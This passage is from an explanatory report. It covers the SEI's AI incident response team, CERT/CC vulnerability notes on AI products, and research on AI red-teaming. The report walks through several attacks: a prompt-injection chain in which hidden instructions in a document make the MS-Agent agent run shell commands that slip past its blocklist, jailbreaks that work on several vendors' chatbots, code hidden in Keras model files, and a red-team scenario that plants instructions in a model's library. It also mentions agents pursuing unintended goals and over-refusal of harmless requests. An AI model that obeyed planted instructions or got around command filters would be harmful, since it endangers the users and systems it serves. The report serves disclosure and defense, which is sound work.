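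### Are AI vulnerabilities cyber vulnerabilities?

Touhill and McIlvenny presented eight lessons at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event, in May 2024. The best known was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". They also said that vulnerabilities occur throughout an AI system, not only in its model, and that the complexity of these systems makes reports harder to prioritize and diagnose. They considered existing security processes mature and said these should evolve to support AI. They also wanted people who build AI to be trained in secure development, and simulated attacks to be run throughout development, when weaknesses are easier to fix.

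Another lesson was that the tools for finding AI vulnerabilities "aren't there yet". A discovery toolset was one of the team's four planned components, so this part was probably still more a goal than a working service. McIlvenny discussed the subject again in the Software Engineering Institute's podcast *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* (2024), which described the same three kinds of threat.

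Touhill argued that AI vulnerabilities should be treated as cyber vulnerabilities because AI systems are software and the reports reaching the CERT/CC resembled what it had seen over more than 30 years. A stronger, practical reason is that if a company accepts that a flaw in its AI product is a cyber vulnerability, its security staff already have a way to receive the report, keep it confidential and prepare a remedy. James Dempsey and Andrew Grotto had reached much the same conclusion in 2021.

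But the reports are a biased sample. People sent them to an organization known for its work on software vulnerabilities, through a form designed for those, and may never have thought to report other kinds of problem. The slogan is also little help in finding a remedy, and a flaw in the model itself may not have one. Touhill and McIlvenny partly allowed for this, since another of their lessons was that AI systems differ from traditional ones in "several interesting ways". *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on the differences and describes a growing disconnect between established vulnerability disclosure and AI security.

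Incident responders have since tended to side with the SEI. At the NIST workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services said that responding to AI incidents was the same planning cycle applied to new assets and new kinds of failure, not a new discipline. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity also opposed starting over, but expected existing plans to fail at particular points. For example, a responder can isolate an infected computer by disconnecting it from the network, but containing an AI agent means taking away its permission to act.

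### The claim to be first

The RSA Conference summary calls the team "the first AISIRT", and Infosecurity Magazine calls it the world's first AI security incident response team. The SEI was more careful in its 2023 announcement, using "world's first" only for the CERT/CC. The institute seems to have coined the abbreviation "AISIRT", so being the first team with that name means little.

The larger claim is plausible if it means the first publicly announced team that takes AI security reports from anyone and coordinates the response. In December 2022, Schwartz wrote in *Introducing AI Incident Responses* that AI had nothing comparable to the security industry's incident response process. The AI Incident Database, which published the post, was already collecting accounts of AI failures, but it did not investigate them for the victims. In October 2023, as AISIRT became fully operational, *Deployment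 Corrections* was still proposing how developers of the most advanced models might organize incident response within their own companies.

Risky Business' *NSA Wants to Protect America's AI* reported that General Paul Nakasone, director of the National Security Agency, had announced an AI Security Center to develop secure AI for defense and national security. He announced it in September 2023, when AISIRT was partially but not yet fully operational. The center's mandate overlapped with AISIRT's, but it focused more on using intelligence and advising on security than on mediating between the public and vendors.

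Companies may also have had teams they did not advertise. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) noted that several corporations were setting up programs for AI incidents, often with staff who had worked in security incident response. No published list shows whether any of these programs started before August 2023.

### Later frameworks for organizations that run AI

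AISIRT is an outside team that organizations call for help. The Coalition for Secure AI wrote its incident response framework for those organizations to use themselves. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced the framework on November 18. It covers preparation, detection, containment, recovery and the review afterward, and it assigns roles much more specifically than anything Touhill and McIlvenny presented. If someone proposes taking a model offline, for example, an engineer carries out the decision, an incident commander is accountable for it, lawyers advise and communications staff are notified. The framework also divides responsibility between the provider, which must secure the model, and the customer, which must control how its own application uses the model.

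The coalition's definition of an incident is much broader than AISIRT's three classes and includes biased decisions and accuracy that declines over time. One example of an incident is an AI agent that closes a curtain when the user only says "thanks" in a chat. This counts as "rogue agentic AI" under the framework, but hidden instructions from an attacker could produce the same behavior, so a responder would still have to answer Touhill's question of whether it was an attack or a defect.

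The framework is less helpful at that point. Its sample playbook for poisoned training data has two working steps: a program scans the data for unusual labels or patterns, and then a person reviews the results and judges whether poisoning is likely. The review is the difficult step, and the playbook's only guidance for it is to compare the results with known patterns of poisoning, which would not help with a new one. Most of the framework's case studies come from academic demonstrations. The main exception is the 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, in which the intruder exploited a badly configured cloud system, not an AI model.

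Japan's AI Safety Institute took another approach in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), which assumes that incidents are inevitable and rates a system on two qualities. Observability is how well people can understand the system's state, decisions and data flow. Controllability is how well they can stop or change what it does. If the Army depot could stop its model but not inspect it, one bad document might force it to shut down the whole service. Staff who could only inspect the model would see the bad advice but be unable to stop it.

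The institute illustrates the problem with three invented incidents. In one, hidden instructions in a list of frequently asked questions make a call center's AI tell customers that all returns are free. Three companies supplied or adapted parts of the system. The two that supplied the model find nothing wrong, nobody has a record of the change, and the cause remains unknown. The institute suggests that with better monitoring, the operator would notice the edit at once and switch to a safe copy.

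That is believable for an edited document, which leaves a trace if someone keeps logs, but less convincing for a fault inside the model. The institute also imagines a shared platform on which AI would detect anomalies, choose how to contain them and learn from the results. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may target AI tools used in investigations, so the platform would itself need protection from attacks on AI.

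Both frameworks would make AISIRT's work easier, because an outside team cannot recover logs that a system's owner never kept. Adoption seems slow. In *Thought for the week*, an opinion column from October 2026, the lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) says that not many organizations have updated their response plans for AI, but recommends the coalition's framework as a resource.

### Little public information about incidents

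When AISIRT helps with a vulnerability, the CERT/CC can publish a vulnerability note. The team has published far less about incidents. When Federal News Network asked whether the team's work would be public, Touhill talked about cooperation with standards bodies but did not say yes or no. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the team finds an attack, finds a defect or never learns the cause.

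Discretion is reasonable because a victim may not report an attack if it expects to read about it later, and an account of how someone fooled a military system could help the next attacker. It is also harder to leave victims out of a useful account of an incident than out of a vulnerability note. According to slides in NIST's *AI Incident Database*, companies cooperate on security threats because everyone benefits, but data about accidents and malfunctions can also be evidence in a product liability case. A company that doesn't know whether it was attacked or shipped a defective model therefore has a reason to keep quiet until it finds out.

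The SEI's AI Division has criticized the resulting lack of information. In August 2023, the month AISIRT began work, Turri and a colleague, Dzombak, presented a paper on the subject, *Why We Need to Know More* (2023). In a talk on that research at the 2026 workshop, Turri reported that public records of AI incidents rely on second-hand accounts and often lack basic information about the system involved. Turri proposed a mandatory federal database of first-hand reports that investigators could check, and a channel for engineers to report failures anonymously, as they can in aviation. The SEI could help design such a database but, as a research center, it cannot require companies to report incidents.

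## AI vulnerabilities the team and the CERT/CC have handled, 2024 to 2026

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) publishes vulnerability notes on some AI cases. The notes credit individual writers, not AISIRT, so outsiders cannot tell which cases AISIRT handled.

### Data left behind in graphics chips

AI developers run most of their calculations on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that are good at multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU program, called a kernel, keeps the numbers it uses most often in a small, fast area called local memory, which holds from tens of kilobytes to several megabytes depending on the chip. Some GPUs did not clear this memory between kernels. A second kernel could reserve the same area and, without first writing its own numbers there, read what the earlier kernel had left, even if the two belonged to different users.

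Tyler Sorensen and colleagues at the security company Trail of Bits found the flaw and named it LeftoverLocals. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes an attack that spies on someone else's chat with a language model. On one AMD GPU, the attacker could collect about 5.5 megabytes of data each time a kernel ran. A language model chooses each word through a long series of multiplications. An attacker who captures the inputs to the last multiplication and has a copy of the same model can finish the calculation and read the answer along with the user.

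The attacker must already be able to run a program on the same GPU. A malicious app on the victim's computer or phone could do so. Another customer on a shared server could too, because the attack worked across containers, which are meant to keep programs apart.

According to SC Media, the CERT/CC began contacting vendors on September 11, 2023. It published its note, VU#446598, 127 days later, on January 16, 2024, after almost three times its standard embargo. The CERT/CC expected that a full repair would need hardware makers, library developers, programmers and standards bodies to cooperate. The Khronos Group, which maintains two GPU programming standards, took part in the disclosure.

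The vendors answered in very different ways. AMD's reply is in its own bulletin, AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, which rates the flaw as medium. CERT/CC reproduces most of the others in a data file that accompanies the note:

| Vendor | Answer | Label in the CERT/CC's file |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Created an operating mode that stops programs from running side by side on the GPU and clears leftover data between them | Affected |
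| Apple | Shipped fixes with its M3 and A17 processors | Affected |
| Imagination Technologies | Released a fix to its customers in December 2023 | Affected |
| NVIDIA | Investigated and found its products unaffected | Not affected |
| Arm | Said the leftover data in the test came from the same program, not another one | Not affected |
| Microsoft | Called the behavior "by design" and closed the case | Not affected |
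| Intel | Did not respond, though Trail of Bits found no leak on at least one Intel GPU | Not affected |

"Not affected" can therefore mean that a company investigated, that it saw nothing to fix, or that it never replied. Qualcomm is missing from the file's list of vendors, although the note names Qualcomm's GPUs as vulnerable. The file does warn that it identifies vendors, not specific products, and that readers should consult each vendor's own advisory.

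How much remained unfixed is also unclear. Apple's statement mentions only processors that were new at the time, so owners of older phones can't tell from it whether their devices were fixed. AMD's operating mode is for "supported products" and would presumably slow down shared machines. Anyone with an unpatched GPU would have to rewrite every kernel that uses local memory so that it overwrites that memory with zeros before finishing. Few users could do this, since they rarely have the source code of the programs they run.

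Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, had its own entry for the flaw, *CVE-2023-4969 hw* (Keshri, 2023). Keshri, a Red Hat employee, opened it in December 2023, and its status was still "new" in September 2025. That status would not have reassured an administrator who checked it, though it may reflect poor record-keeping more than continuing danger.

### A model file that can run code

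A machine learning model saved in Keras, a popular tool for building models with Google's TensorFlow software, can contain code as well as numbers. Developers build Keras models from layers, and one type, the Lambda layer, can hold any Python code. When someone else loads the model, that code can run on their computer with all the permissions of the program that loaded it.

An attacker could therefore download a well-known model, add a Lambda layer that steals files, and upload the result to a public collection. This is much easier than planting a trojan in a model's parameters, because the attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning.

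Keras 2.13 introduced a "safe mode", on by default, that blocked Lambda layers from loading, but it checked only files in the newest of three formats. CERT/CC's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) advised people to upgrade and use the newest format. The note, VU#253266, lists four writers and no outside finder.

The CERT/CC notified Google on January 10, 2024 and published on April 16. Google did not think there was a vulnerability. TensorFlow's security page already told developers that models are practically programs and that using an untrusted one is like running untrusted code. Under that policy, developers should expect that a model can run code.

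The CERT/CC relied on the implicit policy instead. Many newcomers were downloading models from public collections, and might reasonably assume that a model would only compute predictions and would not, for example, contact a network. The CERT/CC thought developers should make their software match that assumption. It published Google's objection in the note and labeled Google "not affected", but still assigned the flaw an identifier, CVE-2024-3660, to give users a reason to update.

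Google was right that a format designed to carry code is unsafe whether or not people expect it to run that code. But a warning on TensorFlow's security page protects only those who read it, while an automatic scanner can find an outdated version of Keras on the computer of someone who hasn't. Google had also accepted part of the argument in practice, since Keras already blocked these layers by default in its newest format. The CERT/CC was asking people to install an existing protection, which made this case easier than the 2020 note on classifiers, for which there was no patch.

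Red Hat's *CVE 2025 9905* reports that Keras ignored safe mode when it read files in the older .h5 format, even if the user had explicitly turned safe mode on. The CERT/CC had mentioned in 2024 that the check did not cover older formats, but the problem did not receive its own identifier until 2025. Red Hat listed no workaround that met its standards for ease of use and stability.

Another vulnerability, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) dates to July 3, 2026, came from a small logic error in Keras 3.14.0. Safe mode can be on, off or not set, and Keras treated "not set" as if someone had deliberately turned it off. This affected programs that rebuilt a layer from its saved description without first turning safe mode on. Red Hat's *CVE 2026 12481* rates the flaw as important and advises developers to turn safe mode on explicitly.

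### The same weakness in rival chatbots

A jailbreak is a way of getting a chatbot to give answers that its safety rules forbid. In January 2025, the CERT/CC published a note about a jailbreak in one company's product, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*. Three months later it had a harder case, VU#667211, in which David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle had each reported a jailbreak that worked, with almost the same wording, on chatbots from several competing companies.

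CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services as vulnerable to Kuzsmar's method: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Liddle's method worked on all of them except Meta AI. The CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published the note on April 25, which gave the first five companies 50 days to respond, Meta 38 and X 17. The note gives no notification date for Microsoft, which makes Copilot.

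The maintainers of a shared software library can fix a flaw once and distribute the fix to everyone who uses their code. Nobody had identified a component that these chatbots shared, so each company had to find its own remedy, perhaps by retraining its model or filtering requests, and could not tell whether a competitor's remedy would work for its own chatbot. The CERT/CC called the weakness systemic but did not explain why the same words worked on models from different companies.

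The companies still depended on one another's silence, because if one had described the jailbreak while announcing its fix, anyone could have tried the same wording on the others. A coordinator therefore has to choose one publication date for all of them. Publishing when the fastest company is ready exposes the rest, but waiting for the slowest leaves the public uninformed about a method that at least two people had already found. The CERT/CC's schedule was close to its usual 45 days for most of the companies. The short notice given to X suggests that the CERT/CC did not restart that period for a company added late.

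Only DeepSeek gave a statement for publication. It had examined an example in which its chatbot seemed to reveal internal settings, and concluded that the model had made them up. DeepSeek considered the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", but promised to keep improving the model's protections. The note lists DeepSeek's status as "not affected" for one method and "unknown" for the other, although the main text lists its chatbot as vulnerable to both. Every other company's status is "unknown".

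A jailbreak can count as a vulnerability under the CERT/CC's definition, regardless of DeepSeek's distinction. The definition requires only that someone can violate a security policy, and a chatbot's refusal to help write malicious software is such a policy. Severity is a separate question. The CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many services.

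According to the note, various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the vendor list contains only one statement, from a company that disputed the finding. Some companies may have answered privately. Readers cannot tell which companies changed their services, and they cannot check a version number, because the companies run these chatbots on their own servers and can alter them at any time.

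The note lists no CVE ID. An ID would have been less useful here than for Keras, since users have no copy of the model for a scanner to find and no update to install. The CERT/CC could offer a confidential way to warn seven competitors and a public record that the same weakness had appeared in all their products.

### Agents that run commands

In late 2025 and 2026, more of the CERT/CC's AI cases concerned what a model can do on a computer. A November 24, 2025 note in the CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* covered "excessive agency", where an application lets a language model take actions without enough safeguards.

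MS-Agent shows how this can go wrong. It is a framework from ModelScope for building AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by using other software. One of its tools lets the agent run commands on the computer's operating system. Itamar Yochpaz reported that an outsider could make the agent run commands of the outsider's choosing, as CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes:

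1. A user asks the agent to summarize a document or analyze some code.
2. The attacker has hidden instructions in that material, and the model treats them as part of its task.
3. The agent passes the attacker's command to the tool.
4. MS-Agent compares the command with a list of forbidden patterns. The attacker has written it in a form that matches none of them.
5. The computer runs the command with all of the agent's permissions, which may let the attacker steal data or alter system files.

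The filter failed for much the same reason as the programs in the file-name case of November 2026. It looked for particular spellings, but the computer also accepted others. The CERT/CC recommended using a list of permitted commands instead, which blocks any command its author did not anticipate. It also advised isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and giving it as few permissions as possible.

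The CERT/CC notified ModelScope on January 15, 2026, received no statement, and disclosed the vulnerability 46 days later, on March 2. With no patch available, it advised using MS-Agent only with content that users trust or have checked. This advice is sound, but it rules out many of the jobs people want an agent for, such as reading unfamiliar web pages.

This case involves both a software flaw and a problem with model behavior, because the filter let the command through and the model obeyed a stranger's document. Lauren McIlvenny had included a separate class for such combinations when she described AISIRT's work. The filter matters more for a repair, since programmers know how to replace it with a stricter one, while nobody has a reliable method of stopping language models from following hidden instructions.

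### Servers that trust model files

Companies that run their own models need software to load them and answer requests. Ollama, a free program that does this, can also shrink a model by quantization, which stores each of the model's numbers less precisely. For example, using four bits per number instead of 16 reduces a seven-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 3.5.

CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), published on April 22, describes a flaw in how Ollama quantizes GGUF model files. An attacker who could upload a model file to an Ollama server could read parts of the server's memory, which may contain sensitive data. VPNCentral's *Hackers Can Abuse Ollama Model Uploads to Leak Sensitive Server Memory* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-5757 and reports that the CERT/CC's note listed no patch when the note was published. The site advised administrators to accept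 uploads only from trusted networks and to replace any passwords or keys that an attacker might have read.

Less than three weeks later, The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reported a very similar flaw with a different identifier, CVE-2026-7482. The security company Cyera had named it "Bleeding Llama". In an out-of-bounds read, a program reads past the end of the intended data and returns whatever is next in memory. The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity. It was present in versions of Ollama before 0.17.1 and probably affected more than 300,000 servers. Both flaws involve the same type of model file, but an upgrade that fixed one did not necessarily fix the other.

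The CERT/CC published at least three notes in 2026 on SGLang, another program for running models. The March and July notes concerned pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, which can carry instructions that run when a program opens the file. In its Keras note two years earlier, the CERT/CC had told developers of AI software to avoid pickle. The April note was about chat templates, short pieces of text stored with a model that arrange a conversation into the form the model expects. SGLang could run an attacker's code while filling in a template from a model file.

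All of these are old kinds of programming mistake. They are probably common in AI products partly because of how people share models. A company that would never run a stranger's program may download a stranger's model without much thought, and the software that loads it is often written as if the model were safe.

### How many cases of each kind

At least 20 of the CERT/CC's notes from 2024 to October 2026 concern AI products, judging mainly by their titles. The count leaves out most of the period from August 2024 to November 2025 and several shorter stretches of 2026, so the true number is probably higher.

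| Class | Notes | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Software defects in tools for building or running models | 8 | SGLang (3), Keras, Ollama, Hugging Face Transformers, ExLlamaV3, MLflow |
| Software defects in agents, assistants and other applications | 8 | MS-Agent, CrewAI, Terrarium, The Librarian, LibreChat, Sentry Seer, Kotaemon, Bisheng |
| Hardware defects | 1 | LeftoverLocals |
| Weaknesses of model behavior | 3 | The two jailbreak notes and the one on excessive agency |

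Some of these cases could be classified differently. MS-Agent belongs partly with model behavior, and excessive agency is arguably a mistake by the people who design applications. LeftoverLocals is a hardware defect that AMD and Imagination addressed without new chips. Ordinary software defects would still be a large majority if all the doubtful cases were moved. Six of the eight notes on tools for building or running models involve code that arrives with a model or other saved data.

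This gives some support to Gregory Touhill and McIlvenny's claim that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. But the notes have the same bias as the reports the two relied on, because people know the CERT/CC for its work on software. Many of the products are also open-source, so anyone can search their code for mistakes, while few outsiders can inspect a commercial chatbot.

The notes are also a poor measure of whether AI products are becoming less secure. According to CERT/CC, six of the 15 notes that became public between February 10 and April 21, 2026 were about AI products, compared with one of the 15 in its list from June 11 to July 16. A single researcher who spent the spring testing AI tools could account for the difference. A note may also cover several vulnerabilities, as the one on CrewAI does, and CERT/CC sometimes retracts notes, as it did in 2026 with one on a home router.

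Vendors and reporters also settle many cases without the CERT/CC. The Keras flaw of July 2026, for example, has a CVE ID but no note of its own in the list for those weeks. Difficult cases are more likely to reach a coordinator, so unresponsive companies like ModelScope are probably overrepresented in the notes. The notes do not show how many reports the CERT/CC received, turned down or still holds under embargo, so nobody can calculate what share of reported AI flaws gets fixed.

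The notes also don't show how often attackers use these flaws. Those on LeftoverLocals, Keras, the rival chatbots and MS-Agent describe what an attacker could do but mention no real victims. Military systems are absent too, although defense is one of AISIRT's priorities. If the team has helped to repair a classified targeting model, that work would not appear in the public database.

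## Studies of AI red-teaming, 2024 to 2025

Outsiders found many of the AI flaws that the CERT Coordination Center has published. A developer can look for flaws first by having people attack its own product, a practice known as red-teaming. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the SEI and elsewhere in Carnegie Mellon University studied how companies and academics were red-teaming AI. They found that the term could mean six months of work by chosen experts or half an hour of typing by a stranger, and that the people doing it often had no particular attacker in mind.

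### How a cyber red team works

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term "red-teaming" to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" playing the Soviet Union faced a "blue team" playing the United States. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes cyber red-teamers as people with offensive hacking skills who try to break into a specific physical or digital target.

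Suppose the Army depot whose language model helps mechanics order parts hires such a team. They first agree on rules of engagement: which systems the team may attack, which adversary it will imitate, what it must not do and when it may publish. The depot might allow fake emails to its clerks but forbid any change to advice that mechanics are following that day. The depot also promises not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules.

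The team then acts as the chosen adversary would. This "adversary emulation" distinguishes red-teaming from a general search for weaknesses. A foreign intelligence service that wants to know which trucks are out of action will behave differently from a gang that wants a ransom. To imitate the intelligence service, the team might trick a clerk into revealing a password, use it to add a document with hidden instructions to the model's library, and collect the repair records that the model then leaks. Afterward, the team shows the depot how it got in and gives a fair assessment of how much the weakness matters. The depot has to work with the team on fixes, and the two must have agreed beforehand who will start the disclosure process if the flaw is in a vendor's product.

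According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Using AI to Defend Against Cyber Threats*, only big companies can afford professional red teams, and even they may use them just once or twice a year.

AI developers adopted the term "red-teaming" but used it more loosely. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recall in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI had heard of red-teaming unless they came from the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON held the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times. It defined the term as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws, including discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behavior, and did not require testers to imitate an adversary.

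### Six exercises and 104 papers

To find out what developers were doing in practice, Feffer and colleagues collected public accounts of six exercises. Five tested single systems: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was the DEF CON event. For each exercise, they examined how the organizers defined red-teaming, what was tested and at what stage, which risks the organizers considered, who did the testing and what happened to the results.

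The exercises differed on nearly all of these points. One looked for risks to national security, while most looked for "harmful" behavior in general. Some organizers ran a single round, and others used early results to decide where to look next. Much depended on who was in the team:

| Team | Time and access | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts | Few limits on time or computing power, and sometimes a version of the model without safeguards | Fields that the organizers did not think to include |
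| Crowd workers or conference visitors | About 30 to 50 minutes per task, through the model's ordinary online interface | Harms that take longer to provoke |
| Other language models | As many prompts as the computing budget allowed, usually with full access to the tested model's parameters | Kinds of offensive answer missing from the data used to train the automatic scorer |

Even when given broad instructions, some crowd workers kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to provoke.

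All six exercises found harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, which is the best argument for holding them. None led a developer to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team has a conflict of interest, while an outside team usually has no power to stop a release. But the six cases came from news stories and company reports, and a company that shelved a model would have little reason to publish an account of it, so the cases can't show that red-teaming never stops a release.

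The public record had other gaps. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the bad behavior. Anthropic was the most open, releasing 38,961 attacks from its work on the first Claude. Nobody published the full cost of an exercise, although doing so would not help attackers and would let outside groups judge whether they could afford similar work.

Academic work was just as varied. Feffer and colleagues searched for papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks and sorted 104 of them by method. In 20, people wrote or collected the attacks by hand. In 42, an AI model helped, usually by generating test questions. Another 14 used a program that keeps altering a prompt until an attack succeeds, and 28 targeted a particular weakness, such as a model's poor handling of less common languages. Some papers assumed an attacker who can only type questions, while others assumed one who can poison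 the training data.

Feffer and colleagues also separated "dissentive" risks, whose definition or seriousness people dispute (such as hate speech), from "consentive" ones, which involve outputs they think a model should never produce (such as leaked private data). Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, 14 with both and two with neither. The researchers thought this was the wrong balance, partly because efforts to prevent disputed harms had led models to refuse harmless requests, such as a question about buying a can of Coke.

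That conclusion is weaker than it looks from the counts. Feffer and colleagues class bomb-making instructions as dissentive because people can find related information in an encyclopedia. They class phishing emails as consentive, although companies write such emails to train their own staff. They concede that real risks lie on a spectrum. Dissentive risks may still deserve most of the attention if users encounter them most often.

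To address this disorder, Feffer and colleagues proposed a bank of questions. Before an exercise, organizers should decide which version of the model to test, which threat to consider, how much risk is acceptable and what would count as success. During it, they should consider what the team is likely to overlook and whether its resources match the adversary's. Afterward, they should record what the exercise cost, who may read the report, who must carry out the fixes and how to tell whether the fixes worked. At the depot, a 50-minute test by crowd workers would be inadequate on resources alone, since a foreign intelligence service can spend months. Feffer and colleagues offered the bank as a starting point and left it to later research to evaluate.

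They considered red-teaming valuable but argued that using it to answer every concern about AI verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. Their criticism covered only what companies had made public, and they allowed that firms might do better work in private. However, regulators and customers often have access only to the public account.

Practices for reporting red-teaming results were still unsettled two years later. According to AI Village, researchers at DEF CON in 2026 presented interviews with 17 practitioners, who agreed that a report should cover the threat model, the methods, the harms the testers provoked and what the developer can do about them. Feffer and colleagues had found much of this information missing.

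### Two sets of papers with little in common

The SEI's next study, *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (2025), was a systematic review that compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming. The reviewers recorded which stages of an engagement each paper covered, from the first agreement with the host to the final report. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results. The red team attacked an AI component in all of the AI papers and none of the cyber papers. None of the AI papers reported planning the engagement with a host, scanning the target, analyzing it for vulnerabilities or breaking in through ordinary software.

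The AI papers also concentrated on direct attacks through the prompt. *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a summary of the review by the security company Adversa AI, reports that 93 of the 99 papers dealt with such attacks. Only eight described responsible disclosure of their findings.

According to Sinha and colleagues, the review faulted AI red teams on three counts:

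- **Threat models.** Researchers often left the attacker undefined, or ignored easier ways to the same end. A jailbreak that extracts information from a chatbot matters less if a web search would find it.
- **Tools.** Cyber teams share well-maintained collections such as Metasploit and Kali Linux. AI tools were mostly research code that nobody kept up to date, and they dealt with the model while ignoring the software around it.
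- **Impact.** Papers competed over small gains in the share of attacks that succeed and paid less attention to what a successful attack would do.

The claim about tools needs some qualification, because CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* examined 23 AI red-teaming tools. Of these, 18 could run tests directly against a model, and five could only assist a tester, for example by generating prompts. The number of tools doesn't show that they were mature, however, and the 18 tested the model itself, which the SEI had complained about.

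A larger problem is that the review compared publications, not red teams. An academic who invents a new jailbreak and tries it on a downloaded model has no host to negotiate with and no network to scan, so the paper will lack those stages. Professional AI red teams may plan carefully and publish nothing. The contrast between zero and 99 may also partly reflect how the papers were sorted, because a paper about breaking into a bank through its chatbot could easily have been classified as AI red-teaming. The review is good evidence that the two research communities seldom read or copy each other, but weaker evidence about how companies test their products.

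### Is AI red-teaming a branch of cybersecurity?

Sinha and colleagues went on from these findings to an argument about how the field should organize itself. Three of the seven authors work at the SEI, among them Keltin Grimes, who had also worked on Concept-ROT, the attack that uses a topic of conversation as a hidden trigger. They hold that AI red-teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming, and their case has five steps:

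1. Most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software.
2. Attackers take the easiest way in and do not care whether it leads through the model or the software.
3. Red-teaming means imitating attackers, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software, is doing it badly.
4. Cyber red-teaming already has the rules of engagement, threat modeling, disclosure habits and tools that AI red-teaming lacks. It also adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.
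5. AI differs from other software in important ways, but cyber teams can learn to handle the differences with help from AI specialists.

They conclude that it would be easier, faster and cheaper to extend the existing practice than to build a separate one.

The first three steps are convincing as far as security goes. In the depot example, the team needed a clerk's password to plant its document, and the document had an effect only because the model followed the instructions in it. Model specialists would probably have missed the password, and network specialists might not have known that a model could be directed this way. But these steps show only that the two kinds of specialist should work together, which they could do just as well in an AI company's safety department as in a cybersecurity team. The case for putting both in cybersecurity therefore depends on the last two steps.

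Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no fix, but argue that cybersecurity has such cases too. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general remedy, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In both cases, engineers block known attacks and add layers of protection to make others harder.

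Unpatchable flaws are exceptions in cybersecurity, where a small change to the code often removes a flaw, but they are closer to the norm in AI models. A cyber team may therefore know what to do about an unpatchable flaw but have little practice in writing reports that contain many of them. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating each unpatchable weakness as a class and each particular form of it as a separate vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center's analysts had likewise wanted to record the flaw in gradient descent as a type of weakness.

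Harm without an attacker is harder to fit into red-teaming, because Sinha and colleagues call imitating an adversary its defining feature. They still want red teams to cover chatbots that feed a lonely user's delusions without anyone trying to misuse them, and AI agents that pursue something their developers never intended. For the chatbot, they would bring in psychologists. They liken the agent to a disloyal employee, whom security staff already know how to plan for. That comparison is useful because it suggests limiting what the agent can reach, but the chatbot case still has no adversary for a red team to imitate.

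Sinha and colleagues also consider the opposing view, that AI is different in kind and should have its own disclosure centers and reward programs for people who find flaws. Supporters of this view fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a quickly changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not. This is inconsistent with their own account, in which AI failures, unlike a forgotten check on a password field, are hard to predict and hard to explain afterward. Their better reply is that individually safe parts can be dangerous in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system out of insecure parts. Someone therefore has to test the combination, and separate institutions would make that less likely.

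CISA's *AI Red Teaming* reaches a similar position with a shorter argument, that AI systems are a type of software and so methods for testing AI must be part of software testing. This adds a government agency's support but no new evidence, because the argument starts from the same premise. Researchers could gather evidence by giving the same AI product to a cyber team, an AI team and a mixed team, all of equal size, for the same number of weeks and comparing how serious their findings were. Sinha and colleagues give reasons to expect the mixed team to do better, but they don't report a trial of this kind.

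Several of their recommendations are worth following whatever the field is called. They recommend that cyber teams repeat tests under varied conditions, because a model may fail only sometimes, and support colleagues who have to read disturbing output. They recommend that AI teams describe a specific attacker in writing and stick to that description. They also recommend that companies protect researchers who act in good faith, which the usage policies of leading AI providers often fail to do.

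### Red-teaming without an attacker

Majumdar and colleagues also draw on cybersecurity and argue that AI red teams look too narrowly at models, but they want red-teaming to cover much more. They divide the work into a "micro" level, which tests the model, and a "macro" level, which examines the whole system from its conception onward, including the people who build and use it. They describe red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking about whether a proposed solution suits the problem, and say it needs teams drawn from several professions.

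At the depot, a macro-level team might ask whether mechanics still check part numbers now that a model supplies them, who notices when a supplier revises a manual, and whether a model should be choosing brake parts at all. A bad answer to any of these questions could lead to a mechanic's death even without an intruder, but a cyber red team that kept to its rules of engagement might never ask them.

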